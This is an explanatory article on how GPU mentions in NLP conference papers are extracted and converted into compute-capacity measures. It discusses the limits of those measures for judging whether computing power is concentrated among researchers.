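# Compute concentration in NLP research: what the GPUs named in papers show about who can do large-scale work

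## GPUs and the shift to large models in NLP

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that deals with human language, including translation, search, question answering and writing. Researchers in the field publish mainly at conferences. Three of the leading ones are ACL (the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics), EMNLP (Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing) and NAACL (the meeting of the association's North American chapter). Papers at these conferences often name the chips used in their experiments, such as eight NVIDIA A100s. Researchers now collect these mentions in bulk as evidence of who in the field has how much computing power. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, did this for 13,921 papers from the three conferences between 2020 and 2025. The reported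 hardware grew much more powerful over that period.

Reading those mentions takes some knowledge of what the chips do and which kinds of research need a lot of them.

### What a GPU does, and what limits it

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that does many small calculations at once. NVIDIA's A100 has 6,912 basic arithmetic units and the newer H100 has 16,896, according to TU Berlin's *GPU Architecture for the Programmer*. GPUs are well suited to training language models, which consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, because they can work on thousands of the products at the same time. Google's TPUs do the same job with a different design, and both are called "accelerators".

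Memory is the strictest limit, because training cannot proceed if a step doesn't fit in it. A language model is a large set of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts little by little. For each parameter, the GPU also has to hold a gradient (which way and how strongly to adjust it) and some running averages used by the optimiser, the routine that makes the adjustments. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, an open-source book on training with many GPUs, gives a total of 16 bytes per parameter for a common set-up: 2 for the working copy of the parameter, 2 for the gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the parameter and 8 for the optimiser. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs 112 GB, but an H100 has only 80 GB. The intermediate results of each training step need additional memory, which grows with the amount of text in the step.

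Once a run fits in memory, the GPU's speed determines how long the run takes. Manufacturers state speed as a theoretical peak, in trillions of arithmetic operations per second (TFLOP/s). *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for the three GPUs that academics most often reported having. The RTX 3090, a desktop card, had 24 GB of memory, a peak of 70 TFLOP/s and a price of $1,300. The A6000 had 48 GB, 150 TFLOP/s and a price of $4,800, and the A100 had 80 GB, 310 TFLOP/s and a price of $19,000. Real training is much slower than the peak, partly because the arithmetic units sit idle until data arrives from memory. When Khandelwal and colleagues calculated training times from the peak figures, the results were one-sixth of the time an ordinary, untuned run took.

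The number of GPUs also matters. Several GPUs can split the arithmetic and pool their memory, but they have to keep exchanging results and sit idle while they wait for them. The exchange is slower between machines than within one, and some universities lack the connection between machines altogether. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academics and found that 41% could not run a job across several machines.

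The same team measured how the three limits combine. They timed a few training steps of several models on various sets of GPUs, scaled the result up to a full run, and kept the fastest time from a search over memory-saving techniques, such as splitting the stored numbers among the GPUs. These are their estimates, in days, for two sizes of Pythia, a family of openly available language models:

| GPU | Memory | 1 billion parameters, one GPU | 1 billion, eight GPUs | 6.9 billion, one GPU | 6.9 billion, eight GPUs |
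|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 24 GB | 370 | 30 | not possible | 1,250 |
| A6000 | 48 GB | 152 | 22 | not possible | 264 |
| A100 | 80 GB | 72 | 9 | not possible | 77 |
| H100 | 80 GB | 34 | 4 | not possible | 32 |

The A100 and the H100 have equal memory, so they differ mostly in speed. Eight RTX 3090s have a combined peak of 560 TFLOP/s, close to the 620 of two A100s, and the two sets take about as long on the smaller model (30 days against 36). On the larger model, however, the eight RTX 3090s need 1,250 days and the two A100s need 488. Chen and colleagues compare papers by multiplying the number of GPUs by their peak speed. This measure would rate labs with these two sets as nearly equal, although one lab can attempt work that is infeasible for the other.

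### Pretraining, fine-tuning, inference and APIs

The hardware a project needs depends mainly on what it does with a model. Pretraining, the first and most compute-intensive stage of training, uses a very large body of text. Pretraining RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, took about 1,000 GPUs for a day.

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto et al., 2023) cites a case in which one GPU took about seven minutes to fine-tune the large version of RoBERTa, on some 400,000 examples, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. That is something like 200,000 times less GPU time than the model's pretraining took, though the comparison is rough because the chips differ. Fine-tuning is possible only if someone has released the model's parameters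 and the available GPUs have enough memory. Adjusting every parameter of a 7-billion-parameter model takes the same 112 GB as pretraining does, though other methods need less.

Running a finished model (inference) needs no gradients or optimiser. At 2 bytes per parameter, the same model takes 14 GB, which fits on a single desktop card.

Researchers who use a model through a paid API need no GPU of their own. They send text to the provider, which runs the model on its own machines. Gil and Jha (2024) point out in *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research*, the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, that API users have no direct access to the models, which limits the research they can do with them. A paper that uses an API may also depend on an enormous amount of computing without naming any chip.

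Most academic work uses relatively little compute. In the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, 70–80% of respondents used GPUs for purposes such as fine-tuning, inference and training small models, while 17% pretrained models, all with fewer than 1 billion parameters. The sample was small, with 50 respondents recruited through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, but the difference between these percentages is large.

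### From laptops to pretrained models

According to Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, most NLP models could be trained on a laptop or an ordinary server around 2009. Some systems already used far more computing power. In *First Tragedy, then Parse*, Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023) recall a 2005 workshop talk where Franz Och of Google showed that translation kept improving as the system was given more text, up to a trillion words and more, on over a thousand processor cores. Academics in the room feared for their grants and dissertations. Large commercial systems led for several years, until a university group with modest hardware clearly won the 2013 annual comparison for translation into English, helped by much more efficient software.

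The current shift to large models began in 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The larger of the original versions trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs, the equivalent of one well-equipped server. Pretrained models soon needed more computing power. Strubell and colleagues estimated that repeating the training at on-demand cloud prices would cost up to $1,472 for ELMo (2018), $12,571 for the smaller version of BERT (2018) and $43,008 for GPT-2 (2019).

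BERT mattered most to ordinary researchers because Google released it and anyone could fine-tune it. In Quanta Magazine's oral history of the field (2025), Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen recalls an "explosion" in which everybody wrote papers about it. GPT-3 followed in June 2020 and was more than 100 times the size of its predecessor. OpenAI kept the model private and sold access through an API. Some researchers dismissed work on it as "API science", experiments on a product that nobody else could reproduce. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and ended whole lines of academic research within days.

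Researchers disagree about how this shift changed the barrier to entry. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria told Quanta Magazine that the barrier had both fallen and risen, because probing a model now takes less knowledge of neural networks but far more computing. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 NLP researchers for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*. One called scaling up "super simple" once you have the GPU, but others thought that people underrate the engineering and considered skilled teams a major resource in their own right.

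### The argument of 2019

Strubell and colleagues gave the best-known statement of the worry that hardware costs shut people out. They argued that researchers with good ideas but no access to large-scale computing cannot carry out those ideas and have to work on something else. They added that this deepens the "rich get richer" cycle of research funding, in which groups with past successes attract more money.

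Their example was a project of their own, a system for analysing sentence structure that won a best-paper award at EMNLP 2018. Training a single model in the cloud cost only $52 to $175. But the project involved 4,789 training jobs over 172 days, most of them to try out different settings. These jobs took 9,998 days of GPU time, equivalent to about 58 GPUs running continuously throughout the project. At $20,000 for a server with eight GPUs, that is $145,000 of hardware, plus electricity. Renting the same capacity in the cloud would have cost up to $350,000. Strubell and colleagues therefore proposed a shared, government-funded computing centre for academics. The United States has since taken a step in that direction with the pilot of its National AI Research Resource, which Gil and Jha's workshop was meant to help plan.

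A companion argument appeared the same summer. Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, used "Red AI" for research that in effect buys better results with massive computing, and wrote its cost as a proportion:

Cost(R) ∝ E × D × H

"Green AI" treats the computing behind a result as proportional to the computing needed to process one example, multiplied by the size of the training data and the number of experiments. In the sentence-structure project, the number of experiments was the main reason the total was so high. In a sample of 60 papers from three AI conferences, "Green AI" found that 90% of the ACL papers aimed at accuracy and only 10% argued for a gain in efficiency. It proposed that reviewers reward efficiency too, so that "any inspired undergraduate with a laptop" could still write a first-rate paper. It also called for papers to report the number of arithmetic operations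 behind each result, which does not depend on the hardware. This has not become routine, so readers still have to estimate computing from the GPUs that papers name.

Both papers are now dated in their prices and in the models they discuss. They also argued about exclusion more than they measured it. Strubell and colleagues established what one project cost but did not count the researchers who lacked computing resources. Lee and colleagues came closer to measuring exclusion with a July 2021 survey of the ACL community. Of 312 respondents, 57.4% said that in the past year a lack of computing had stopped them from running experiments important to a project. No one from Africa responded, and a survey of people active in a field will miss anyone the costs had already kept out.

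### Four claims to test

The case that hardware mentions expose a harmful concentration of computing power strings together four claims:

1. Hardware mentions reveal who has access to hardware.
2. That access is concentrated in a small share of papers, people or organisations.
3. The concentration feeds itself.
4. Rising costs keep people from adapting NLP technology to their own tasks, languages and organisations.

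These claims do not depend on one another. Surveys could show that compute is concentrated even if GPU mentions in papers turned out to be useless as evidence, and costs could keep people from adapting models even without a self-reinforcing cycle.

A mention records the hardware used for one paper, which may be less than the researchers could have used. The first claim would be weaker if mentions matched poorly with the access researchers report, or if many papers that relied on heavy computing named no chips. Gil and Jha give a reason to expect some mismatch. Many AI professors spend part of their time at companies, where they use large computing resources for research they often are not allowed to publish, so papers can miss this access.

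The claim that compute is concentrated would be in doubt if labs had fairly equal capacity. Apparent concentration could also come from counting papers rather than labs. If every lab published one paper on a huge experiment and nine on small ones, compute use would vary widely between papers even though the labs were equal.

Compute concentration reinforces itself only if hardware brings in rewards, such as citations, awards or accepted papers, that lead to more hardware. The loop would break if modestly equipped work earned recognition about as often, or if poorer groups regularly caught up, as they did in machine translation by 2013. Saphra and colleagues expect poorer groups to catch up again, and note that BERT, once beyond many small labs, now runs on a laptop. They concede, though, that the computing behind large language models has doubled in less than a year, much faster than chips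 improve, so a lab that has caught up with the 2018 model may be further than ever from the newest one.

The price of pretraining is weak evidence for the fourth claim, because people who adapt a model start from one that somebody else has paid to train. The claim would be false if people with one ordinary GPU or a small API budget could adapt models well enough for their purposes. It would also be false if people who go without adapted models lacked something other than hardware, most likely text. Saphra and colleagues wrote in 2023 that machine translation was still impossible for the vast majority of the world's 7,000 or so languages, and they named data as the bottleneck.

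## How a hardware mention becomes a measure of computing capacity

Testing whether hardware mentions reveal access to computing power requires converting phrases such as "8 NVIDIA A100 GPUs" into numbers that can be compared across thousands of papers. Chen and colleagues did this mostly by machine and checked the results against papers they had labelled by hand. Several choices in their method affect how much computing power a paper's researchers appear to have had.

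### From a PDF to a chip and a count

The collection starts in 2020, by which time reproducibility checklists had made hardware reporting more comparable across the three conferences.

The papers come as PDFs, which record where characters sit on a page but not always their reading order. Chen and colleagues converted them to plain text with MinerU, an open-source tool. According to *MinerU* (2024), the tool first detects the regions of a page, then uses separate models to recognise text, tables and formulas. *MinerU2.5* (2025) compares such tools and reports that the output of one version of MinerU differed from the correct text by about 2% in academic papers and 42% in slides. A single misread digit can still change a GPU count, for example from 8 to 3.

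Chen and colleagues then deleted each paper's introduction and related work section, because authors often describe other people's experiments there. This also removes some genuine mentions, such as when authors say only in the introduction that their method runs on a single GPU.

They cut the remaining text into pieces of 3,000 characters, each overlapping the one before by 300. A statement like "we trained on four V100s with 32 GB of memory" is far shorter than the overlap, so at least one piece contains all of it. Short pieces separate the relevant sentence from irrelevant tables and accounts of earlier methods, and make processing more efficient and reliable. They can also separate related facts. If a paper names its chip in the main text and gives the number of chips in an appendix ten pages later, no piece contains both.

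A large language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, extracted the hardware from these pieces. Its instructions were to list only accelerators used in the paper's own experiments, with a name and a number for each. The number was the one in the text, or 1 if the text clearly described a single device, and otherwise stayed blank. In one of the worked examples in the instructions, an imaginary paper reports using eight A100s and mentions that Smith et al. used 64 V100s, and the correct answer lists only the A100s. The model was also told not to mistake footnote markers for quantities, since a raised 4 after "GPUs" can look like a count once the PDF has become plain text.

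The input totaled about 274 million tokens (word fragments), or roughly 20,000 per paper. Chen and colleagues merged duplicate records and kept the passage each one came from, so a number can be traced back to its sentence.

### How often the extraction is right

To measure the accuracy of this step, one author labelled 400 papers by hand. After a pilot round in which the two annotators refined the rules, a doctoral student independently labelled 120 of the same papers. Comparing the two sets of labels shows how consistent the human answers are, which limits how reliably they can be used to judge the program's answers.

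The standard measure of such agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* gives the formula:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of papers on which the annotators agreed, and Pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each annotator found usable hardware evidence in 70% of the papers, labels assigned at random at that rate would match on 58% of papers (0.7 × 0.7 plus 0.3 × 0.3). If the annotators agreed on 117 of the 120 papers, or 97.5%, kappa would be (0.975 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.94.

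Chen and colleagues obtained a kappa of 0.94. On McHugh's scale in *Evaluating inter-rater reliability*, anything above 0.90 is "almost perfect". But this kappa covers only whether a paper contains valid evidence. The two trained annotators recorded the same GPU model for 90.83% of papers and the same number of GPUs for 87.50%, so they disagreed about the number in one paper out of eight and had to return to the text to settle it.

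For the language model, Chen and colleagues used precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of the model's answers that are correct. Recall is the share of the correct answers that the model found. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score combines precision and recall and lies closer to the lower of the two, so a model cannot score well by listing every possible chip or only the most obvious ones. For chip names alone, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a precision of 0.918, a recall of 0.948 and an F1 of 0.933. When the count also had to be right, recall was 0.894, F1 was 0.879 and precision was 0.865, meaning that roughly one in seven of its name-and-count pairs was wrong.

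Three other language models took the same test:

| Model | F1 for chip name | F1 for name and count |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.933 | 0.879 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 0.932 | 0.882 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.930 | 0.845 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.874 | 0.832 |

Gemini was marginally better on pairs, but Chen and colleagues chose DeepSeek after weighing accuracy against cost. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini, the weakest of the four, in another large study of hardware mentions, *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, to extract GPU data from papers on large general-purpose models. Two researchers also checked 312 papers by hand. They found a GPU count in 172 papers, while GPT-4o mini found one in only 116, about two-thirds as many. In the test by Chen and colleagues, the same model recovered 80% of name-and-count pairs. The two figures measure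 slightly different things, but counts from different studies are clearly not interchangeable, even when the studies use the same extraction model.

The F1 scores probably overstate how well the method worked on the full collection, because most of the 400 test papers were chosen from those whose authors said they had reported their computing details. Authors who submit through ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system of these conferences, fill in a checklist that asks whether they reported the size of their models, their total computing budget and their computing infrastructure. Those who answer yes have to name the section. The completed checklists became public only with EMNLP 2025, under a policy set out in ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). Chen and colleagues drew most of their test papers from that conference and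 used the section references to find the relevant passages.

This saved a lot of searching, but it made the test set unlike the rest of the collection. Most of its papers date from a single year, so it shows little about how well the extraction works on papers from 2020 or 2021. It also favours papers that report their hardware. About half the papers in the full collection name no identifiable chip, and for any of these the language model could report hardware that the authors never used. Because the test set has few such papers, it will contain few of these errors.

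### From a chip's name to its speed

Authors write the name of the same chip in many ways, such as "V100 32G", "Nvidia V100-32GB" or "Tesla V100". Chen and colleagues standardised the spelling, removed uninformative words such as "GPU" and "device", and looked up the resulting name in a hardware catalogue. They built the catalogue from manufacturers' documents and a dataset by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Each variant of a chip has its own entry in the catalogue, with its memory, speed and other specifications.

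The look-up was deliberately cautious, accepting exact matches, and alternative names only if they pointed to a single device. Common short forms such as "A100" had separate rules that used the memory size, if the paper gave it, to pick a variant. If a real chip was missing from the catalogue, Chen and colleagues added it by hand. The language model had no part in this step, so identical names always led to identical entries. The F1 scores apply only to the extraction, and Chen and colleagues give no comparable score for the look-up.

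The catalogue entry gives the chip's theoretical peak speed for "Tensor FP16/BF16" arithmetic. FP16 and BF16 are two ways of storing a number in 16 bits, half the traditional 32. Tensor cores are GPU circuits designed to multiply tables of such numbers. Peak speed depends heavily on the format. For the A100, NVIDIA (2021) lists 19.5 TFLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and 312 in 16-bit arithmetic on the tensor cores. It also lists 624 for models with many zero parameters, which let the chip do less work. Epoch AI's entry for the A100 uses about 312.

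The 16-bit figure suits current practice because language models are usually trained with most of the arithmetic in that format. It is less suitable for the oldest papers in the collection. According to NVIDIA (2019), the V100 has a peak of 112 TFLOP/s on its tensor cores but only 14 TFLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. For a team that trained in 32-bit arithmetic on V100s, the method therefore overstates the theoretical peak speed by a factor of eight.

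### The formula and a worked example

Chen and colleagues define a paper's capacity as the largest configuration it reports:

capacity of paper i = max over g of (nᵢ,g × p_g)

Here g ranges over the GPU models in the paper, nᵢ,g is the number of GPUs of model g, and p_g is the peak speed of one of them.

If a paper reports four V100s for some experiments and eight A100s for others, the V100s come to 4 × 112 = 448 TFLOP/s and the A100s to 8 × 312 = 2,496 TFLOP/s. The paper's capacity is the larger figure, 2,496 TFLOP/s.

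Taking the maximum avoids double counting, since papers often mention the same machines more than once. Adding the two figures would give 2,944, which seems fairer to a lab that owns both sets, but it could also overstate what a lab has. Suppose a paper reports training a model on a lab's eight A100s, testing it on four of them and measuring its speed on one. The sum would be 13 A100s, or 4,056 TFLOP/s, though the lab has only eight. Authors who described their experiments in more detail would seem to have more hardware.

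The capacity figure is an underestimate whenever the configurations are separate machines. Authors also leave configurations out. In a survey by Hao and colleagues, respondents said they often ran experiments on several set-ups and reported only the one that had supported the largest set of experiments. If the mention is accurate, the figure is therefore best read as the minimum hardware the authors could use at some point in the project, which makes it a reasonable but incomplete indicator of access.

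Using the maximum also makes some extraction errors much more harmful than others. If the language model misses the four V100s in the example, the paper's capacity stays the same. But if it wrongly attributes to the paper 64 V100s that belonged to a team it cites, the capacity rises from 2,496 to 7,168 TFLOP/s, nearly three times the true figure. Such errors move papers towards the top of the ranking and could exaggerate how concentrated computing power is. The F1 score gives every name-and-count pair the same weight, so it doesn't measure how often the largest pair in a paper is wrong.

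The formula does not include time, so eight A100s have the same capacity whether a team used them for an afternoon or for half a year. Strubell and colleagues' project ran thousands of training jobs, but its capacity would be based only on the largest set of GPUs named in the paper. Capacity gives some indication of the size of the machines available to a team, but very little of how much computing the team used.

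### Hard cases

Many mentions are less straightforward than "8 NVIDIA A100 GPUs". The table applies Chen and colleagues' rules to some typical wordings, with capacities calculated from NVIDIA's peak speeds.

| Wording in the paper | What goes into the record | Capacity in TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| "We trained on 8 A100 80 GB GPUs" | A100 80 GB, count 8 | 2,496 |
| "Experiments ran on A100 GPUs" | A100, no count | 312, assuming one GPU |
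| "We used GPU servers" | No identifiable chip | None |
| "Smith et al. trained on 64 V100s" | Nothing | None |
| "We retrained the baseline on 8 A100s; our method needs one" | A100, counts 8 and 1 | 2,496 |
| "We used 4 V100s" | V100 in a default variant, count 4 | 448 to 520, depending on the variant |

When a paper named a chip without a count, the annotators had to leave the count blank rather than infer it from the size of the model or the usual number of GPUs in a server. For some analyses, Chen and colleagues later filled the blank with a 1, treating it as the smallest number consistent with the paper. But the wording often implies more. For example, "A100 GPUs" is plural, which means at least two, so the minimum is 624 TFLOP/s.

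Some papers describe their hardware too vaguely to identify the chip. They mention only "GPU servers", for example, or "an 80 GB GPU", which could be an A100 or an H100. Chen and colleagues also left out the names of rented cloud machines, although a provider's documentation would often identify the chips inside. The capacity analysis excludes these papers rather than counting their capacity as zero. It also excludes papers that mention no hardware or only a paid API.

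Hardware used in a cited paper never counts, even if it appears in the same sentence as the authors' own. When authors compare their method with an existing one, called a baseline, the baseline's hardware counts only if they used it to retrain or run the baseline themselves, not if they merely report what its creators used.

This is sensible for measuring access, because a team that retrained a baseline on eight A100s evidently had access to eight A100s. But it can be badly misleading about how much computing power the research itself required. In the table's example, the paper's main contribution might be a method that works on a single GPU, yet the paper gets the same capacity figure as one whose own method needs all eight. This problem is especially likely with papers on efficiency, since they often compare a method that needs little compute with one that needs much more. A poorer lab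 might therefore have been able to use a paper's method even if the paper has a high capacity figure.

The last row concerns GPU variants. NVIDIA sold the A100 with 40 or 80 GB of memory, but both versions have the same peak of 312 TFLOP/s, so guessing the wrong one does not change the estimated capacity. The amount of memory does affect what the hardware could do. For example, fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model in full needs 112 GB, which takes two 80 GB cards or three 40 GB cards.

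The V100's variant also affects its speed. NVIDIA lists peaks of 112 TFLOP/s for the standard plug-in card, 125 for a version that fits a special server board and 130 for a faster plug-in card. When a paper specifies only "V100", Chen and colleagues assign a default variant and note this in the record. In their results, the most common chip of 2020 to 2022 is the 16 GB plug-in card, which suggests that many bare mentions of "V100" were counted as that card.

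An error of this kind changes the capacity by at most 16%, which is minor when papers differ by factors of ten or more. But the server-board version exchanges data with other GPUs at 300 GB per second, compared with 32 GB per second for the plug-in card. The capacity figure does not include this difference, which can matter far more than the small gap in peak speed when training a model across several GPUs.

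### Two samples

Chen and colleagues use two samples because some papers name a chip without stating how many were used. The "model-reported" sample contains the 6,900 of 13,921 papers (49.6%) that name at least one chip the researchers could match to the catalogue. The "strict" sample contains the 5,360 of those papers (38.5% of the total) that also state the number of chips used. To check their citation results, Chen and colleagues later applied the same procedure to 9,917 papers from Findings, a companion publication for papers outside the main conference programme.

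The larger sample suits questions about which chips researchers name and how often. Chen and colleagues rely mainly on the strict sample for statistical models that relate capacity to other features of a paper, because they can calculate capacity there without filling in a missing chip count.

The remaining 1,540 papers, 22% of the larger sample, do not give a number of GPUs and are assumed to have used one. This is a safe minimum for any single paper, but it can distort measures of inequality across the group. The median among papers that give a number is four GPUs. If the others are similar, most of them have a recorded capacity well below the true one, and hardware looks more unequally spread than it is. However, a team that used 500 GPUs without reporting the number would also be recorded as using one, which could make inequality look smaller. Because the true counts are unknown, comparisons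 between papers are safer in the strict sample, although it covers fewer than four papers in ten.

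## What hardware mentions leave out

Estimates of who has computing power rest on the minority of papers that name the chip and give the number used. We can infer little when a paper mentions no hardware, because the authors may have used no GPUs, used many without saying so, or paid a company to run a model for them. Papers that describe their hardware usually omit how long the authors used it. Much of the largest-scale work also never appears at these conferences.

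Each of these omissions can distort an estimate of concentration, and they do not all push it the same way.

### Papers that name no hardware

Hardware reporting has improved. Chen and colleagues could identify a GPU model in about 30% of papers from 2020 and 57% of papers from 2025. The share with both a model and a count rose from about 15% to 49%. In 2020, half the papers that named a chip didn't say how many were used, and by 2025 that had fallen to about one in seven. Over the whole period, 54.8% of EMNLP papers named a chip, compared with 50.2% at ACL and 31.1% at NAACL.

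The rise in hardware reporting makes comparisons over time risky. If small labs started reporting their hardware later than large labs did, the typical reported capacity would drop even if nobody's hardware had changed.

Within a single year, the effect of missing papers depends on who is missing. Suppose 20 papers all use the same chip. Ten use one GPU, six use four, three use eight and one uses 64. The top fifth (four papers) has 88 of the 122 GPUs, or 72%. Here is how that figure changes if some of the papers do not report their hardware:

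| Papers that do not report | Papers left | Share held by the top fifth of those left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 72% |
| The ten with one GPU | 10 | 64% |
| Five of the six with four GPUs | 15 | 78% |
| The five largest | 15 | 40% |

In this example, hardware looks more evenly spread when either the smallest or the largest users are missing, and more concentrated when mid-sized users are missing. Omitting the largest users distorts the estimate by far the most.

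Hardware mentions probably leave out some of the smallest and largest experiments. *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?* (2026), a machine-learning paper, answers "No" to a standard checklist question about computing, explaining that all its experiments ran on a single CPU or GPU in minutes to hours. Researchers running such small experiments may see little point in describing the machine. A company running large ones may prefer not to reveal how many chips it has.

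Chen and colleagues tested whether papers with industry authors disclose less about their hardware. They excluded papers that used Google's TPUs and analysed the remaining 13,745, holding year, conference and topic constant. Papers with industry authors were 0.9 percentage points less likely to name a GPU (95% confidence interval from 4.5 points less to 2.7 points more) and 1.0 point more likely to give both a model and a count (from 2.5 points less to 4.5 points more). Neither difference is distinguishable from zero, and a gap much larger than five points is unlikely.

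That is reassuring for comparisons between companies and universities, but much less so for measuring concentration, because the test compares types of organisation, not amounts of hardware. A company that reported the hardware for its eight-GPU projects but not for its 500-GPU ones could have the same disclosure rate as a university. The papers alone cannot show whether this happens, because the size of an unreported configuration is unknown. Year, conference, topic and organisation together explained only 8–9% of the variation in whether a paper reported its hardware. Such figures are often low for yes-or-no outcomes, but most of the reasons for not reporting hardware remain unknown.

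### What authors say they used

Authors can supply some of the hardware details that their papers omit. In late 2024, Hao and colleagues surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT. They recruited through university email lists and social media, and offered a $20 gift card. Authors gave GPU counts for 288 of the papers, and the other 24 had used other kinds of processor.

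Two researchers also searched the 312 PDFs for the same details. For each detail, the table shows the authors' answers, the number of PDFs that "contained" it (the study's word), and the gap the study reports between papers and authors.

| Detail | Papers whose authors supplied it | PDFs that "contained" it | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of GPUs | 288 | 172 | 59.7% |
| Type of GPU | 292 | 141 | 48.3% |
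| GPU hours | 281 | 249 | 88.6% |

The last two columns contradict each other. The figure of 172 is 59.7% of 288, 141 is 48.3% of 292, and 249 is 88.6% of 281. The papers counted as missing the information are therefore exactly the ones that the text describes as containing it.

The text most likely contains an error, and 172 PDFs *lacked* a GPU count. Chen and colleagues found any sign of computing consumption in fewer than four papers in ten, so it would be surprising if 249 of 312 papers gave their GPU hours. GPT-4o mini also found a GPU count in 116 PDFs, which is 288 minus 172. If this is an error, the survey gives no evidence that GPT-4o mini overlooked a third of the counts that human readers could find. Depending on the reading, about 40% or 60% of the papers whose authors knew the number of GPUs did not report it.

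The number of GPUs stated in a paper often differed from the number used. Of the 140 papers with both figures, 65 (46.4%) used more GPUs than they stated, 21 (15.0%) used fewer, and 54 (38.6%) matched. Some respondents explained that the extra GPUs went into experiments they left out of the final paper. The 140 may include the 24 papers that used no GPUs, since it equals 116 plus 24. If so, some of the matches may be trivial.

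The survey's wording could also have produced some of the disagreement. The item "number of GPUs that I used in this paper" did not specify whether to add up GPUs across separate machines. An author who trained a model on eight GPUs and tested it on four others might answer 12, though the paper correctly gives eight as its largest set-up.

These errors affect measures of concentration only if they vary with the size of the project. If every paper reported half of the GPUs used, each would still have the same share of the total. If large projects left out proportionally more, concentration would be higher than it appears from the papers. The published percentages show the direction of each error but not its size.

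The respondents were probably more open about their hardware than most authors. GPT-4o mini found a GPU count in 37% of their papers, but the rate in the full collection was much lower. The exact rate is unclear because Hao and colleagues give differing totals for the collection. They combined 5,889 accepted papers with 751 that authors had withdrawn or the ICLR conference had rejected, then removed 123 duplicates to reach 6,517. Elsewhere they count 613 withdrawn and rejected papers.

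The disclosure rates also come in two versions. In one, 16.8% of papers give the type of GPU and 24.7% give its memory. In the other, 16.5% give the number of GPUs and 24.2% give the type. Both versions use the same counts, 1,096 and 1,608 papers, but the first divides them by 6,517 and the second by 6,640, the number of papers before duplicates were removed. About one paper in six gave one detail and one in four gave another, but the two versions disagree about which details these were, so the labels are unreliable.

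Both rates are well below that of Chen and colleagues, who identified a chip in half the papers they examined. The difference may come partly from the weaker extraction model and partly from the choice of papers, since Hao and colleagues covered only papers on foundation models and included general machine-learning conferences.

### Why checklists have not closed the gap

NLP conferences have used checklists to ask authors about computing since 2020. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 responses to the first checklist, from four conferences in 2020 and 2021. The checklist covered computing infrastructure, average running time and number of parameters, among other items. Authors had to say whether they reported each item, but they did not have to report it. Among submissions that did not link to their code, only 29.8% claimed to report all the items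 on computing efficiency, and 21.2% reported none.

The checklist may still have helped. The team compared the responses with 50 EMNLP 2018 papers that earlier researchers had checked by hand, and reporting was higher in the responses for eight of ten items. Rates then barely changed over the year the responses cover. The improvement may also be smaller than it looks, because people overstate what their papers contain. Magnusson and colleagues note that 38.8% of 2019 submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, claimed to provide code, but the figure fell to 27.7% once reviewers checked.

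ACL Rolling Review's *Arr Changes December* (2021) announced the current checklist in December 2021. Under the official guidance, authors should report the total computing budget of all experiments, including those that did not lead to the published results, and may give an estimate. ACL Rolling Review does not reject a paper for a justified "No", but misleading answers can lead to rejection without review.

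Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, examined all 3,214 checklists from EMNLP 2025 and its Findings volume. Authors answered "Yes" far more often to questions about experiments than to those about human participants or potential risks. In the main conference, 44.9% of the explanations for a "No" were empty or no longer than ten words, though this share was lowest in the section on experiments. In 2.8% of checklists, authors said they had run no computational experiments but then answered "Yes" to a question about the details of those experiments. Jinnath and Zhao did not check whether the "Yes" answers were true.

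An author can honestly answer "Yes" without reporting the number of GPUs, because a single question covers the number of parameters, the total budget and the infrastructure. An author who gives the model's size and names an A100 could reasonably answer "Yes". This helps explain why "Yes" answers can be common even though only about half of the 2025 papers give both a GPU model and a count.

Hao and colleagues report that disclosure tends to be higher at conferences that require it. The rise since 2020 fits that pattern but does not show that checklists caused it, since more papers may have included experiments worth describing.

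### Hours of use

A project's computing use is usually measured in GPU-hours, the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours they ran. Chen and colleagues looked into measuring it this way and concluded that they could not do so from the papers.

The sample contained 240 papers, 15 from each of 16 combinations of conference and year, and all of them reported using GPUs. In their passages about hardware, 92 papers (38.3%) gave some indication of how much compute they used, such as running time, the number of runs or the number of tokens processed. Some gave a duration and others a number of runs, so calculating total GPU-hours for most of them would require guesswork.

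The true figure may be somewhat higher than 38.3%, because a paper could give its running time in a different place from its hardware. The sample also gives each conference and year equal weight, though the conferences have grown, so 38.3% is not an estimate for the collection as a whole.

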